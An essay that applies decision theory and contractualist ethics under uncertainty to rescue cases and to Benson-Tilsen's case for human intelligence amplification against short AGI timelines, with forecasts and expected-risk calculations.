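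An adviser can be useful without knowing where the miners are. In a variation by Kolodny and MacFarlane, the adviser knows only how the water will behave. If the rescuers leave both shafts open, a clay wall will collapse and all the water will flow into B. If they block A, the sandbags will eventually give way and half the water will flow into each shaft. Blocking A is now the way to be sure of saving nine miners, whichever shaft they are in.

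Parfit stipulates that the rescuers must act before they can locate the men, which rules out searching first. Without that stipulation, knowing the location would let the rescuers save ten miners instead of nine in the standard case. Searching would also carry little risk, since nine miners survive if the water arrives while both shafts are open.

With the jammed gate, rescuers who knew the location would save one miner in the 80% case and ten in the 20% case. That averages 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.8, compared with 2 if they go straight to gate B. But if the search carries a risk r that the flood arrives before they can open either gate, they save 2.8 × (1 − r) on average, which is more than 2 only if r is below about 29%.

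Less reliable information may not help the rescuers. As an example of an unexpected adviser, Kolodny and MacFarlane mention physicists who hear sounds from A while running an experiment in a neighbouring shaft. Suppose the physicists identify the correct shaft 70% of the time, wherever the miners are. If they report A, the probability that the miners are there rises from 80% to about 90%, and gate B is still slightly better. If they report B, gate B is better still. The rescuers would choose gate B whatever they heard, so they shouldn't wait for the report. If the physicists are right 90% of the time, a report of A raises the probability of A to about 97%, and the rescuers should switch to gate A. Listening then increases the expected number saved from 2 to 2.52.

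The critic's best suggestion is to question the rescuers' assumption that the jammed gate A can save only one person. Suppose they might be able to free it completely, which would save all ten miners if they are there, but a failed attempt would leave no time to save anyone. An attempt with a 25% chance of success saves 0.8 × 0.25 × 10 = 2 miners in expectation, as many as gate B does. If the chance is higher than 25%, gate A is the right choice. Because the miners are probably in A, trying to free its gate can be worthwhile even when the attempt is likely to fail.

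If the chance of freeing the gate is only 20%, the attempt saves 1.6 miners in expectation, and the rescuers should prefer gate B, which saves 2. But suppose a quick inspection would show whether the gate can be freed. One time in five it can, and working on it saves 8 in expectation. Otherwise the rescuers go to gate B and save 2. The average is 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.2, so inspecting first saves 1.2 more lives than going straight to gate B. Finding out where the miners are would save even more. If the miners were in A, the rescuers would try to free the gate and save 0.2 × 10 = 2 on average. If they were in B, the rescuers would go to gate B and save all 10. The average is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 10 = 3.6, a gain of 1.6 lives. For a planner, searching for the miners corresponds to getting a better forecast of which scenario is actual, and inspecting the gate corresponds to researching whether anything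 could work in the more likely one. With these numbers, inspecting the gate is better than going straight to gate B if the risk that the flood arrives before the rescuers can act is below 37.5%. For the search, the limit is about 44%. If there is time for only one, the rescuers should search for the miners unless the inspection is noticeably less risky.

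## Who could complain if the chosen plan saves nobody

If the rescuers go to gate B and the miners turn out to be behind gate A, the miners' families may feel that the rescuers abandoned them, even though the choice was right on the evidence. On this reading, the "this world" objection is about fairness, because people died in the scenario everyone thought more likely while the effort went into the other one. Whether anyone can fairly complain depends partly on whether the same people are in danger in both scenarios.

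Suppose 1,000 people will all die in both scenarios unless a plan saves them. Plan P from the first example gives each of them a 30% chance of survival in the optimistic scenario and none in the more likely one, while plan Q gives each of them a 2% chance in both. In a comparison case, a storm will hit one of two towns of 1,000 people each, either the northern town (80% likely) or the southern town (20%). It will kill everyone in that town who isn't rescued. The only rescue team must set out before the storm's course is clear. If it goes to the town that is hit, it can save 20 people in the north, where the roads are bad, or 300 in the south.

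| | Saved in the 80% scenario | Saved in the 20% scenario | Expected lives saved | Added chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan P | 0 | 300 | 60 | 6 points for everyone |
| Plan Q | 20 | 20 | 20 | 2 points for everyone |
| Team goes north | 20 | 0 | 16 | 1.6 points for each northerner |
| Team goes south | 0 | 300 | 60 | 6 points for each southerner |

P and the southern mission each have a four-in-five chance of saving nobody. But P gives everyone a better chance than Q does, whereas the southern mission takes away the northerners' only chance of rescue.

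### Better odds for everyone

Contractualism is useful here because it compares individuals' complaints instead of adding them up. In T. M. Scanlon's version, an act is right only if it is justifiable to each person it affects, so no number of mild headaches can outweigh one death. As Rüger (2018) explains in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, contractualists disagree about how to apply this to risk. Ex ante contractualists look at each person's prospects before anyone knows the outcome. For them, a complaint against a 0.1% risk of death is a thousandth as strong as a complaint against certain death. Ex post contractualists look at what happens to people afterwards. If they know that somebody will die, they count that person's complaint in full, even if they can't say who.

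Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, defends the ex ante approach with a case about a million children who will die of a virus without a vaccine. One vaccine saves them all but leaves each with one paralysed leg. Another gives each child a 99.9% chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying, so about 1,000 will die. Ex post contractualists choose the first vaccine, because a child who dies has a much stronger complaint than one who can't use a leg. Frick chooses the second. Suppose that for Ann, one of the children, life with a paralysed leg is worth 8 on a scale where death is worth 0 and full health 10. The first vaccine is then worth 8 to her and the second 0.999 × 10 = 9.99, so someone who cared only about Ann would choose the second, and the same is true for every other child. But Frick would reject a vaccine that was certain to fail 1,000 children whose names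 we knew, because those children would have no chance of being saved.

Hare (2016), in *Should We Wish Well to All?*, also starts from single individuals. He argues that it is fine to act in one person's expected interests, and that an interaction with a group may consist of many interactions with individuals. He concludes that we should do what is best in expectation for everybody.

A planner can defend P in the same way. If the more likely scenario turns out to be the real one, 20 people die whom Q would have saved. But if nobody could have known who those 20 would be, each of the thousand had a 6% chance of survival under P and only 2% under Q, so anyone who cared only about surviving would have asked for P.

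The rescue team can't defend itself to the northerners this way, because going south doesn't improve their prospects. In such cases, Frick compares individual claims and satisfies the strongest. Whichever group the team doesn't go to loses its whole chance of rescue. That loss is 1.6 points for each northerner and 6 points for each southerner, so the team should go south.

The northerners can reply that they are in much greater danger, since without a rescue a northerner has an 80% chance of dying and a southerner 20%. *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"* (John 2014) discusses this tension between saving the greater number and saving those most at risk. Someone who gives priority to people in greater danger could send the team north, but only by valuing a one-percentage-point increase in a northerner's chance of survival more than 3.75 times as much as the same increase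 for a southerner.

The northerners have a better argument if the southern town is larger. Suppose 10,000 people live there and the team can still save only 300. The expected number saved is still 16 in the north and 60 in the south, but each southerner now gains only 0.2 × 3% = 0.6 percentage points, so a northerner has the stronger claim. On Frick's approach, the team should go north whenever the southern town has more than 3,750 people.

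Frick faces this problem in his own example, in which we can either save a trapped miner, Jones, or make the mine safer for future workers. Frick would save Jones even if the safety work would cut the risk of a fatal accident from 3% to 1% for each of 100 people. With 1,000 workers, the safety work would save 20 lives in expectation, and he accepts that at some number like this we should let Jones die. He therefore thinks contractualists must also consider the total loss of life. Rüger objects that a theory that relies this heavily on other principles isn't worth much by itself. But anyone who accepts Frick's correction has a reason to send the team south however many people live there.

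### The people whom the other plan would have saved

Rüger's main objection is that the ex ante approach can sacrifice someone merely because we don't know who it is. In his example, a villain has put 26 hostages in separate glass boxes. He will shoot either at the one box with thin glass, killing the person inside, or at the other 25, whose thick glass will stop the bullets but produce debris that permanently disfigures the occupants. If you can see that Zeta is in the thin box, contractualists agree that you should spare her. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has a 1-in-26 chance of being in the thin one. Suppose a disfigured life is worth 9.5 out of 10. The expected value for each hostage is then 9.62 if the villain shoots at the thin box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others. Ex ante contractualists must therefore let him kill the person in the thin box, and Rüger can't see why opaque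 glass should make that right.

The people whom Q would have saved could be in the same position as Zeta. Suppose Q is a drug that works only for the 20 people in the thousand who have a rare gene, and there is no time to test for it. On the planner's evidence, everyone has a 2% chance of survival under Q, but those 20 would certainly live. Mahtani argues in *Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle* that the principle of doing what is in everyone's expected interest isn't completely defined. In the drug case, for instance, Ann's prospects are better under P, but the prospects of "the oldest person with the gene" are better under Q, and Ann may be that person.

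Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, would count the complaints of those 20 people in full. He discusses a government that must release a hazard over either Florida, where a man called Bob Johnson will lose his leg, or California, where the one person among forty million with a certain genetic predisposition will die. Nobody knows who that person is, but Steuwer thinks they can object to certain death, and not merely to a one-in-forty-million risk. Likewise, the 20 people with the gene could object that P cuts their chance of survival from 100% to 6%. If P would help people at random, nobody else loses more than 30 points when the planner chooses Q, even in the optimistic scenario. The 20 are particular people in the actual world, and their complaint is serious even though the planner can't name them.

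If it is still a matter of chance whom Q would save, Steuwer discounts the complaint, as Frick does. Ex post contractualists don't have to, and Steuwer suggests that they should instead consider the complaint of whoever turns out to have the strongest one, discounting it only by the chance that nobody has a complaint. If the team goes south, there is an 80% chance that northerners it could have saved will die, compared with a 20% chance for southerners if it goes north. Someone who compares only the strongest complaint on each side will therefore send the team north. The same reasoning favours Q over P, even though P gives everyone better odds.

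So the critic can find support in ex post contractualism, but that view has an implication that is hard to accept. The team would have to go north even if it could save only one person there and all 1,000 in the south. James describes the wider dilemma in *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012). Contractualists who consider actual outcomes find it hard to justify the risks of most public policy, but if they consider only expected outcomes, it is unclear how their advice differs from ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

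P is easier to defend if the thousand people will all live or all die together. Suppose P has a 30% chance of saving everyone in the optimistic scenario, and Q has a 2% chance of saving everyone in either scenario. Choosing P leaves at most a 2% chance that people die who would have lived under Q, while choosing Q leaves at least a 5.6% chance that people die who would have lived under P. Even for an ex post contractualist, the strongest complaint is against Q. So the two approaches agree on P when a danger threatens to kill everybody.

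It can also matter whether the people a plan would help exist yet. Zameska (2025), in *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*, imagines that we must either fire at someone with a revolver that has one of its six chambers loaded, or destroy a closed box that has a one-in-six chance of containing someone. The expected number of deaths is the same, but Zameska would destroy the box, because we know there is a person in front of the gun and we owe them a justification, while the box may be empty. If the danger in the optimistic scenario is decades away, many of the people P would save may never be born, so a critic could use this argument in favour of Q. But Zameska compares options with equal expected losses, and P saves three times as many people as Q in expectation.

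### Deciding as if one knew

The title of Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve's 2012 paper, *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, sounds like the critic's own advice. In their example, a stranger named Teresa can give one of two medicines to Adam and Bill, two children who are about to go blind. The first leaves both with considerably impaired sight, worth 0.8 on a scale where full sight is worth 1. The second gives one child full sight and leaves the other severely impaired, at 0.65, with equal chances for each. Its expected value for each child is (1 + 0.65)/2 = 0.825, so it is better for both ex ante.

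Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve think Teresa should choose the first medicine anyway. They assume that she rightly cares about inequality, and that if she knew which child would have poor sight, she would rather give both children 0.8, whether that child was Bill or Adam. She can work this out without knowing which child it will be. Their principle is that when you know you would rightly rank two options the same way in every possible state of the world, you should rank them that way now.

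This principle doesn't favour Q. With full information, the planner would choose Q in the likelier scenario and P in the optimistic one, and the rescue team would go wherever the storm was heading. No option is best in both scenarios, so the principle doesn't apply. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve say that if Adam were the only patient, their argument would give Teresa no reason to avoid the gamble, because she would prefer a different medicine depending on what she learned. They add that the argument doesn't apply when everyone would do well or badly together.

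Teresa already has the knowledge she needs, but the critic needs knowledge that she lacks. He could try loosening the principle and telling planners to do whatever they would *probably* do with full information. That would favour Q, but Parfit rejected that rule in the miners case. The principle does count against a plan that improves everyone's odds by leaving a few people much worse off in every scenario, because a planner can foresee their complaint without predicting which scenario will occur.

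### Choosing a plan that will probably fail

A planner who can answer every complaint may still be uneasy about a plan that has an 80% chance of achieving nothing. In *On expected utility, part 2*, Joe Carlsmith defends choices of this kind, such as taking a 1% chance of saving 1,000 people over the certainty of saving one. If all thousand are drowning and the safe option saves one of them at random, each has a 0.1% chance of living under the safe option and a 1% chance under the risky one, so all of them would want the risky one. Carlsmith suspects that someone who refuses it may want to be a person who saved a life, even though refusing makes everyone ten times less likely to live.

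Carlsmith thinks it shouldn't matter whether we know whom the safe option would save. If it did, everyone should be willing to pay to keep us from finding out. Rüger agrees that knowing names shouldn't matter but draws the opposite conclusion, that we should treat an unknown victim as we would treat Zeta. A planner who defends P when Q would certainly save 20 people with a rare gene has to side with Carlsmith, and would have to choose P even if a list of those 20 names turned up.

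Carlsmith has another argument, which doesn't depend on what people would want. Applied to P, it treats the optimistic scenario as drawing ball 5 from an urn of five numbered balls. P saves 300 people if ball 5 is drawn and nobody otherwise. Ann is one of the 300. Saving her on ball 1 instead would be just as valuable, because the two balls are equally likely. Moving 60 of the 300 to each of the other four balls in the same way leaves 60 on ball 5. The new plan saves 60 people whichever ball is drawn, which is clearly better than Q, which saves 20.

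A risk-averse planner won't accept those steps, because each one makes the number saved more predictable, and the planner cares about predictability. The philosopher Lara Buchak has developed a theory that permits this attitude. It starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a weight that can be lower than the improvement's probability. If the weight is the square of the probability, P scores 0.2² × 300 = 12, while Q scores 20 because its result is certain. In the storm case, going north scores 0.8² × 20 = 12.8 and going south scores 12. So a moderate aversion to risk is enough to reverse both choices.

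But the people in danger, like the trapped miners, don't have this reason to prefer the option with the worse odds, however much they dislike risk. Scharding (2021) objects in *Contractualism and risk preferences* that ex ante contractualists overlook how much people's attitudes to risk differ. This is a good objection in the vaccine case, where a cautious parent could prefer a certain disability to a small risk of death, but it has no force in a choice between two chances of survival. If everyone will live or die together, even a risk-averse planner should choose P, because the group, like each person in it, then has only two possible outcomes.

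When some people can survive without the others, a planner can have a better reason for caution than wanting to have saved someone. If 20 survivors could keep a community or a language alive, the first 20 lives saved would matter more than the next 20. The urn argument then fails, because it assumes the value of saving Ann doesn't depend on who else survives. Carlsmith acknowledges that lives are an easy case for his method partly because this assumption is plausible for them.

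A more general worry is that the same reasoning could justify almost any long shot. Carlsmith also presents a small chance as a series of larger ones. Someone might be indifferent between saving a certain number of people and flipping a coin to save twice as many or none. If they accept that trade seven times in a row, they should also be indifferent between saving one person for certain and a 0.8% chance of saving 128. The argument also works for seventy flips. If there is no limit to how good an outcome can be, this reasoning requires the planner to give up any certain benefit for a tiny chance of something good enough, which philosophers call fanaticism. Carlsmith concedes that fanaticism follows directly from maximising expected utility without such a limit, and calls it a red flag.

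Choosing P doesn't require fanaticism. With 1,000 people at risk, a plan that works in only one scenario can beat Q's 20 lives only if that scenario has a probability above 2%. Counting future generations doesn't change this if their existence is worth the same in both scenarios, since it multiplies the benefits of P and Q equally. Fanaticism becomes a danger when a planner imagines a vastly better future in one scenario and lets its value make up for a negligible probability. A planner can refuse to do that and still take a 20% chance seriously.

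Small probabilities are also harder to estimate. A reader of Carlsmith's essay suggests that saving one person feels right partly because, in a real emergency, nobody could be sure that the chance of saving the thousand was 1%. If it were below 0.1%, saving the one person would also be better in expectation. An error of less than one percentage point would still leave P ahead of Q.

A good argument for P doesn't make its failure acceptable either. Carlsmith warns against giving up on winning, or using the long odds as an excuse afterwards. Planners who choose P should keep trying to make it work in more scenarios.

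### What the northerners are owed

If the team goes south, the northerners bear the whole burden of a decision that benefits only other people. Tossing a coin might be fairer. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve describe, without committing themselves to it, a view on which a fair chance has value even for someone who loses, because it remains true afterwards that they had it. But a coin toss would save (16 + 60)/2 = 38 people in expectation, 22 fewer than going south. That is a large loss to accept for raising each northerner's chance of survival by 0.8 percentage points. The case for a coin toss is even weaker in the choice between P and Q, because P already gives everyone an equal chance.

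Compensation may be a better remedy. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, considers Jeb, an Amish farmer who gets no benefit from air travel and loses an arm when debris falls from a plane. Each person under the flight paths had only a one-in-a-million chance of such an injury, so ex ante contractualists can justify air travel. But Endörfer argues, in what he calls the callousness objection, that they can't explain why Jeb should be compensated for losing an arm and not just for a tiny risk of losing one. Ex post contractualists can explain this more easily, and Endörfer thinks that allowing risky activities on condition of compensation makes their view less prohibitive than critics suppose.

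The northerners' claim is weaker than Jeb's, because the storm harms them and the team only fails to help. Still, the callousness objection is a reason not to tell them that they lost only 1.6 points each and can ask for nothing more. Compensation can't help the dead, so help must reach the northerners before the storm. Any boats or buses that the southern mission can spare should go north. The team should also tell the northerners at once that it isn't coming, so that they don't wait for it. If the news prompts 20 people to leave who would otherwise have stayed, it will save as many northerners as the team could have.

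## A slow plan against a fast danger: human intelligence amplification and AGI

Benson-Tilsen's plan to raise a more intelligent generation through reprogenetics, a form of human intelligence amplification, has almost the same structure as plan P. In his *FAQ* of August 2026, he answers the objection that AGI will arrive first. He thinks that researchers have probably learned enough about which genes matter from data on people already alive, and that most of the remaining work is in stem-cell biology. In the comments, he says his target is to give parents the option of safely having a child with an expected IQ of about 175, a level that roughly one person in a million reaches.

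The plan is slow because children take 15 to 20 years to grow up. If the technology takes ten years to develop, the children take twenty to grow up, and their work takes another ten, the rescue comes in year 40, a date Benson-Tilsen uses in his own examples. He accepts that the plan would be too late if AGI arrived within 15 years. Critics who expect it that soon conclude that the plan's benefit is tiny, and that anyone who wants smarter people in time should try to amplify adults. This is a numerical form of the "this world" objection. The critics think his plan belongs to a scenario that probably isn't the actual one, but they don't accuse him of deserting anyone.

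### The third worker and the three-thousandth

Benson-Tilsen first asks whether you would rather be the 3,000th person working on AI safety, the 300th working on AI regulation or the 3rd working to speed up intelligence amplification. Someone who correctly believes that AI safety matters more will usually go into it without checking how many others have done the same. If everyone reasons like this, almost nobody works in the less important field, which he calls a collective mistake.

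Suppose the nth person to join a field adds 1/n as much as the first. If two fields are equally important, the 3rd person in one then adds 1,000 times as much as the 3,000th in the other. Even if AI safety were 100 times as important as amplification, the 3rd person in amplification would do ten times as much good as the 3,000th in AI safety.

That assumption makes small fields look more promising than they are. Making eggs and sperm from stem cells requires expensive laboratory science, and three people without a laboratory may achieve nothing. But the argument does refute critics who infer that if most of the danger lies in an early AGI, the next person should work on that danger. Thousands of people may already have done the easiest work there.

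### How close is AGI?

Benson-Tilsen next argues that no one should be very confident that AGI, which he defines strictly as a system able to take over the world, will arrive soon. He considers a forecast such as "more than 80% within 15 years" unjustified. In his view, AI systems have improved quickly because companies trained them on an enormous amount of human writing, so they are good at what people have already shown how to do. They still need far more examples than people do, and they are still poor at coming up with good new concepts. He therefore sees no strong evidence that researchers have found most of the ideas that AGI requires.

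Benson-Tilsen had defended this view in *Do confident short timelines make sense?* (2025), a written dialogue with the researcher Abram Demski. Demski compared AI progress to water rising exponentially behind a dam. Benson-Tilsen answered that the water came from a second dam upstream, the stock of human data, which was already fully open. Demski thought the first flood would burst another dam, because even an AI with no originality could combine all existing human ideas about AI and quickly turn them into working code. He imagined research programmes that now take 30 years shrinking to a few weeks. Over the dialogue, Demski's probability that the dangerous kind of AI would exist by about 2030 fell from 50–60% to about 30%. Benson-Tilsen's was 1% or less.

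Much of what has happened since favours Demski. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures how long a task can be, in hours of skilled human work, before a model fails at it half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months on mostly software tasks and has reached 27 hours for the best public models. It was about one hour in March 2025. A commenter on the 2025 dialogue who shared Benson-Tilsen's doubts said that passing 8 to 16 hours on realistic software tasks would change their mind. METR's tasks have checkable answers and may be tidier than ordinary work, but 27 hours is well beyond that threshold.

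*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's conclusion that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's own contribution to the research probably explains most of the increase. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check these findings. Tom Davidson, who studies how AI might accelerate its own development, still shifted his forecast strongly towards an earlier date. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), he adds that a shortage of computing power could slow progress later.

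Benson-Tilsen expects AI to help little with the most important research, because writing code isn't the bottleneck. He can reply that METR measured the work companies already do, not the search for missing ideas, a distinction he drew in 2025. That defence is consistent, but it makes his claim very hard to test. Someone who doesn't know which ideas are missing should treat a doubling in pace as at least some evidence that the search is speeding up too.

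The mathematics results of late 2026 test him more directly. In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus (OpenAI, *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, 2026). In early December, an Anthropic model settled the decades-old invariant subspace problem with a five-page counterexample (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?*, 2026). Two days later, six papers appeared in which an OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture (GeekRadar, *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere*, 2026).

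In the dialogue, Benson-Tilsen said that in the next few years language models probably wouldn't do insightful science on their own, or come up with many mathematical concepts that mathematicians find as interesting as human ones. He never made the same prediction about proofs, and in the comments on the *FAQ* he says he has never expressed much scepticism about AI proving theorems. When a reader asked about some earlier AI solutions to open problems, he answered that proving something new is a broader category than inventing a concept that others go on to use.

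His first prediction now looks wrong, unless solving famous problems that had defeated experts for decades doesn't count as "insightful science". The second may still hold, since mathematicians need time to find out which new concepts are worth keeping. Demski had warned that people can always redefine creativity as whatever AI can't do yet. That charge applies only partly to Benson-Tilsen, because he specified in advance what he thought AI wouldn't do, but fewer of those things now remain beyond it.

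METR's newer tests of judgment offer him some support. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and that its staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These tasks are closer to the kind of thinking he has in mind than programming is.

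The heads of AI laboratories expect AGI soon. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind now expects it in two to three years, down from three to five earlier in 2026, according to *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026). He uses the term in its usual sense, and proposes testing for it by training an AI only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity. His co-founder Shane Legg puts the chance of what he calls "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at about 65%, according to *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (Digg, 2026).

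AI company leaders have an interest in sounding optimistic, but their recent record is good. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Forecasters with the best record in geopolitics underestimated progress the most, and AI experts also underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months took between six and 18. If Hassabis's forecast is wrong by the same factor, AGI in his sense will still arrive within nine years.

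Neither Hassabis nor Legg is forecasting a system that could take over the world, and nobody knows how long it would take to get from the AI they forecast to such a system. It might not take long, since an AI with all human cognitive abilities could also do AI research. So a well-informed person could now put more than 80% on AGI within 15 years, even in Benson-Tilsen's sense, and Benson-Tilsen's plan needs a defence that also works for people with that estimate.

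### Forty years instead of fifty

He thinks few ways to survive are left, and that people should prepare for any that remain, even if each is unlikely. He counts human intelligence amplification among them, but not solving alignment directly, which he compares to asking the ancient Greeks to reach the moon in 15 years. If AGI comes in five years and alignment isn't easy, he sees little that anyone could do. He still wants people to try, but he thinks the lack of options should count against that scenario when they set priorities.

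He then calculates how much work done now would reduce the risk, assuming that AGI kills everyone unless a rescue comes first and that the work brings the rescue forward from year 50 to year 40. The work makes a difference only if AGI would have arrived between those years, so the reduction in risk equals the probability that it would. If AGI has a chance h of arriving in each year, given that it hasn't arrived already, the chance of getting through n years is (1 − h)ⁿ, and the reduction is (1 − h)⁴⁰ − (1 − h)⁵⁰. At 5% a year this is 0.129 − 0.077, or about 5 percentage points. At 10% a year it is about 1 point.

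The first two rows below are his examples. The third describes someone who is 90% sure that AGI will come within 15 years but thinks that, if it doesn't, the chance will be only 2% a year after that.

| Chance of AGI | AGI within 15 years | Rescue in year 50 is in time | Rescue in year 40 is in time | Reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% a year | 54% | 7.7% | 12.9% | 5.2 points |
| 10% a year | 79% | 0.5% | 1.5% | 1.0 point |
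| 90% by year 15, then 2% a year | 90% | 4.9% | 6.0% | 1.1 points |

The person in the third row is more confident of an early AGI than the one in the second, yet has slightly more reason to support the plan. A constant 10% chance of AGI each year leaves almost no chance that it takes longer than 40 years. It also implies that someone who had waited 30 years without seeing AGI would still expect it as strongly as on the first day. Most people would conclude by then that they had misunderstood something, and the person in the third row allows for this. As with plan P, nearly all of the plan's value comes from the chance that the planner is wrong about AGI.

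Demski's forecast shows the same effect. He expected the yearly chance of AGI to fall steeply after about 2030, when companies can no longer keep multiplying their spending on computing. Benson-Tilsen found such a steep fall implausible and thought the probability should be spread more smoothly over time, but a steep fall would help Benson-Tilsen's plan. If the chance of AGI is 30% in the first five years and 2% a year afterwards, a rescue in year 40 instead of year 50 cuts the risk by 6.3 percentage points. If the yearly chance stays at the level that gives 30% in five years, the earlier rescue cuts the risk by only 2.9 points.

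### How much of this is realistic?

The calculation assumes that the rescue is certain to work once the new generation has had its ten years. Benson-Tilsen says only that such people would have a better shot than we do. They might solve alignment, keep a stronger ban in force or persuade society not to take the risk, but they might also fail. The calculation also assumes that the work gains ten years. If the rescue has a 30% chance of working and the work has a 50% chance of gaining ten years, the reductions in the table shrink to 15% of their size, which is about 0.8 points at 5% a year, 0.14 at 10% a year and 0.17 in the third row. If AGI also has an even chance of going well without any rescue, these figures are halved.

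The gain of ten years may be the weaker assumption. One commenter on the *FAQ* says that the timelines of people in AI safety have almost no effect on whether the research happens, because law and social stigma hold it back. Benson-Tilsen answers that tens of people have told him short timelines are a main reason they think reprogenetics won't help. They may both be right, since a few dozen more supporters could matter to a tiny field without changing the law. If those supporters bring the rescue forward from year 50 to year 49, the total risk falls by 0.4 percentage points at an annual risk of 5%, 0.06 at 10% and 0.1 in the third row, even if the rescue is certain to work.

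These numbers are small, but a tenth of a percentage point of eight billion people is eight million. The calculation also leaves out that the same technology could lower children's risk of disease whether or not AGI is dangerous. The plan would therefore do some good even in the scenario without danger, where plan P does nothing. Benson-Tilsen would prefer society to judge reprogenetics without considering AI at all, partly because he worries about treating children as a means to an end.

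The rescue date matters too. At 10% a year, bringing the rescue forward from year 40 to year 30 raises the chance that humanity survives until then by 2.8 percentage points. That is almost three times the gain from moving it from year 50 to year 40, because humanity is more likely to still exist in the earlier decade. Benson-Tilsen points out that if a society has only one long-term way to survive, bringing it forward by a year helps as much as extending a pause in AI development by a year. This is correct if nobody can build AGI during the pause, since either change removes one year of exposure to the risk.

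A pause and a slow plan also strengthen each other. If the risk is 10% a year, bringing the rescue forward from year 50 to year 40 raises the chance of surviving until then by 7.9 percentage points after a 20-year pause, compared with 1.0 without the pause. The slow plan will probably come too late without a pause, but a pause alone only postpones the danger, which is why Benson-Tilsen asks people who campaign only for a pause, "We pause, and then what?" He adds that people who get their pause will regret not having started on the longer-term solution in 2026, and that he regrets having spent years on alignment instead of starting on amplification a decade ago.

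### Smarter people on both sides

Cleverer people could also build AGI sooner. The *FAQ* openly leaves out the reasons amplification might increase the risk, but several commenters raise them. One argues that attempts to interest very intelligent people in AGI have so far mainly accelerated AI, and that the world lacks good judgment. Another points out that if more people work on building AGI than on preventing disaster, a general rise in intelligence helps the builders more.

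Suppose the yearly chance of AGI is otherwise 5%, the new generation starts work in year 30, and the rescue comes in year 40 instead of year 50. The plan loses all its benefit if the new generation raises the yearly chance to 9.75% during its ten years of work, making each of those years about as dangerous as two ordinary ones. That would be a large effect for one generation of researchers, but METR's finding at Anthropic suggests that the pace can double when enough new intelligence enters the field.

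Benson-Tilsen replies that humanity needs people who are both wise and very intelligent, and that the technology can at least supply the intelligence. He also hopes that a credible way to get the benefits of AGI without the danger would weaken the motive to build it, though he presumes the effect isn't very large. Neither reply shows that the new generation would work to reduce the danger rather than add to it. But if AI systems do most research by year 30, extra human researchers may make little difference either way.

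Amplifying adults would avoid the wait for children to grow up. A commenter adds that adults can consent and that researchers would see results much sooner. Benson-Tilsen accepts the logic and says he would probably join an adult project on the scale of the Manhattan Project if one existed. Without one, he doubts that amplifying adults would be faster. Nobody knows how to make an adult brain much more intelligent, so researchers would have to try one method after another, and each trial could take months or years. With reprogenetics, the billions of people already alive serve as a natural experiment.

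He may be right about the odds and still choose the wrong project. Suppose an adult method, if it works, brings the rescue forward from year 50 to year 25, while reprogenetics is certain to bring it forward to year 40. At 5% a year, the adult project is the better choice if it has more than a 26% chance of working. At 10% a year it needs only 14%, because a late rescue is worth so little. In the third row of the table it needs 34%, because waiting is less risky after the dangerous first 15 years. So a strong belief in an early AGI doesn't always favour the faster project, because the choice also depends on how dangerous the planner thinks the later years would be.

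Critics also object that reprogenetics repeats the errors of eugenics. Benson-Tilsen replies that eugenics imposed one idea of good traits on everyone, whereas he wants parents to choose for their own children.

### What could the same effort do about an early AGI?

A moderator of LessWrong, the forum that hosts the *FAQ*, selected it for wider attention and called the argument basically correct, despite expecting AGI sooner than Benson-Tilsen does. The moderator thinks the argument should convince even people who are confident that AGI will come soon, unless they reject its premise that people today can do little to change the outcome if AGI comes very soon.

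The table shows how strong this premise has to be. Suppose that the same effort, spent on an early AGI, would raise the chance of survival by x points if AGI comes within 15 years and do nothing otherwise. In the third row, the expected effect of that effort is 0.9 × x, so it beats the slow plan's 1.1 points if x is more than about 1.2. After the discounts for failure, the slow plan is worth 0.17 points, and x needs to be only about 0.2. At a constant 10% a year, the thresholds are about the same. At 5% a year, they are 9.6 points before the discounts and 1.4 after.

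Plan Q in the opening example added 2 points. If work on an early AGI can add as much, it is better than the discounted slow plan in all three rows. Believing that an early AGI is "pretty intractable" is therefore not enough to justify the slow plan for someone with short timelines. They have to believe that work on an early AGI would gain less than a fifth of a percentage point if AGI did come early. In a comment on *Broad timelines*, Ryan Greenblatt favors working on an early arrival. One of his reasons is that he expects people to think more realistically about a future that is close.

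But x measures what additional effort would achieve, and thousands of people already work on AI safety. The 3,000th person there may well add less than the 3rd person in amplification. Crowding is therefore a reason to expect a low x even if AI safety is tractable. This makes the portfolio argument more important to Benson-Tilsen's case than his claim that little can be done about an early AGI. But the portfolio argument can justify only a limited shift of people into amplification, because the advantage of joining a small field disappears as more people join.

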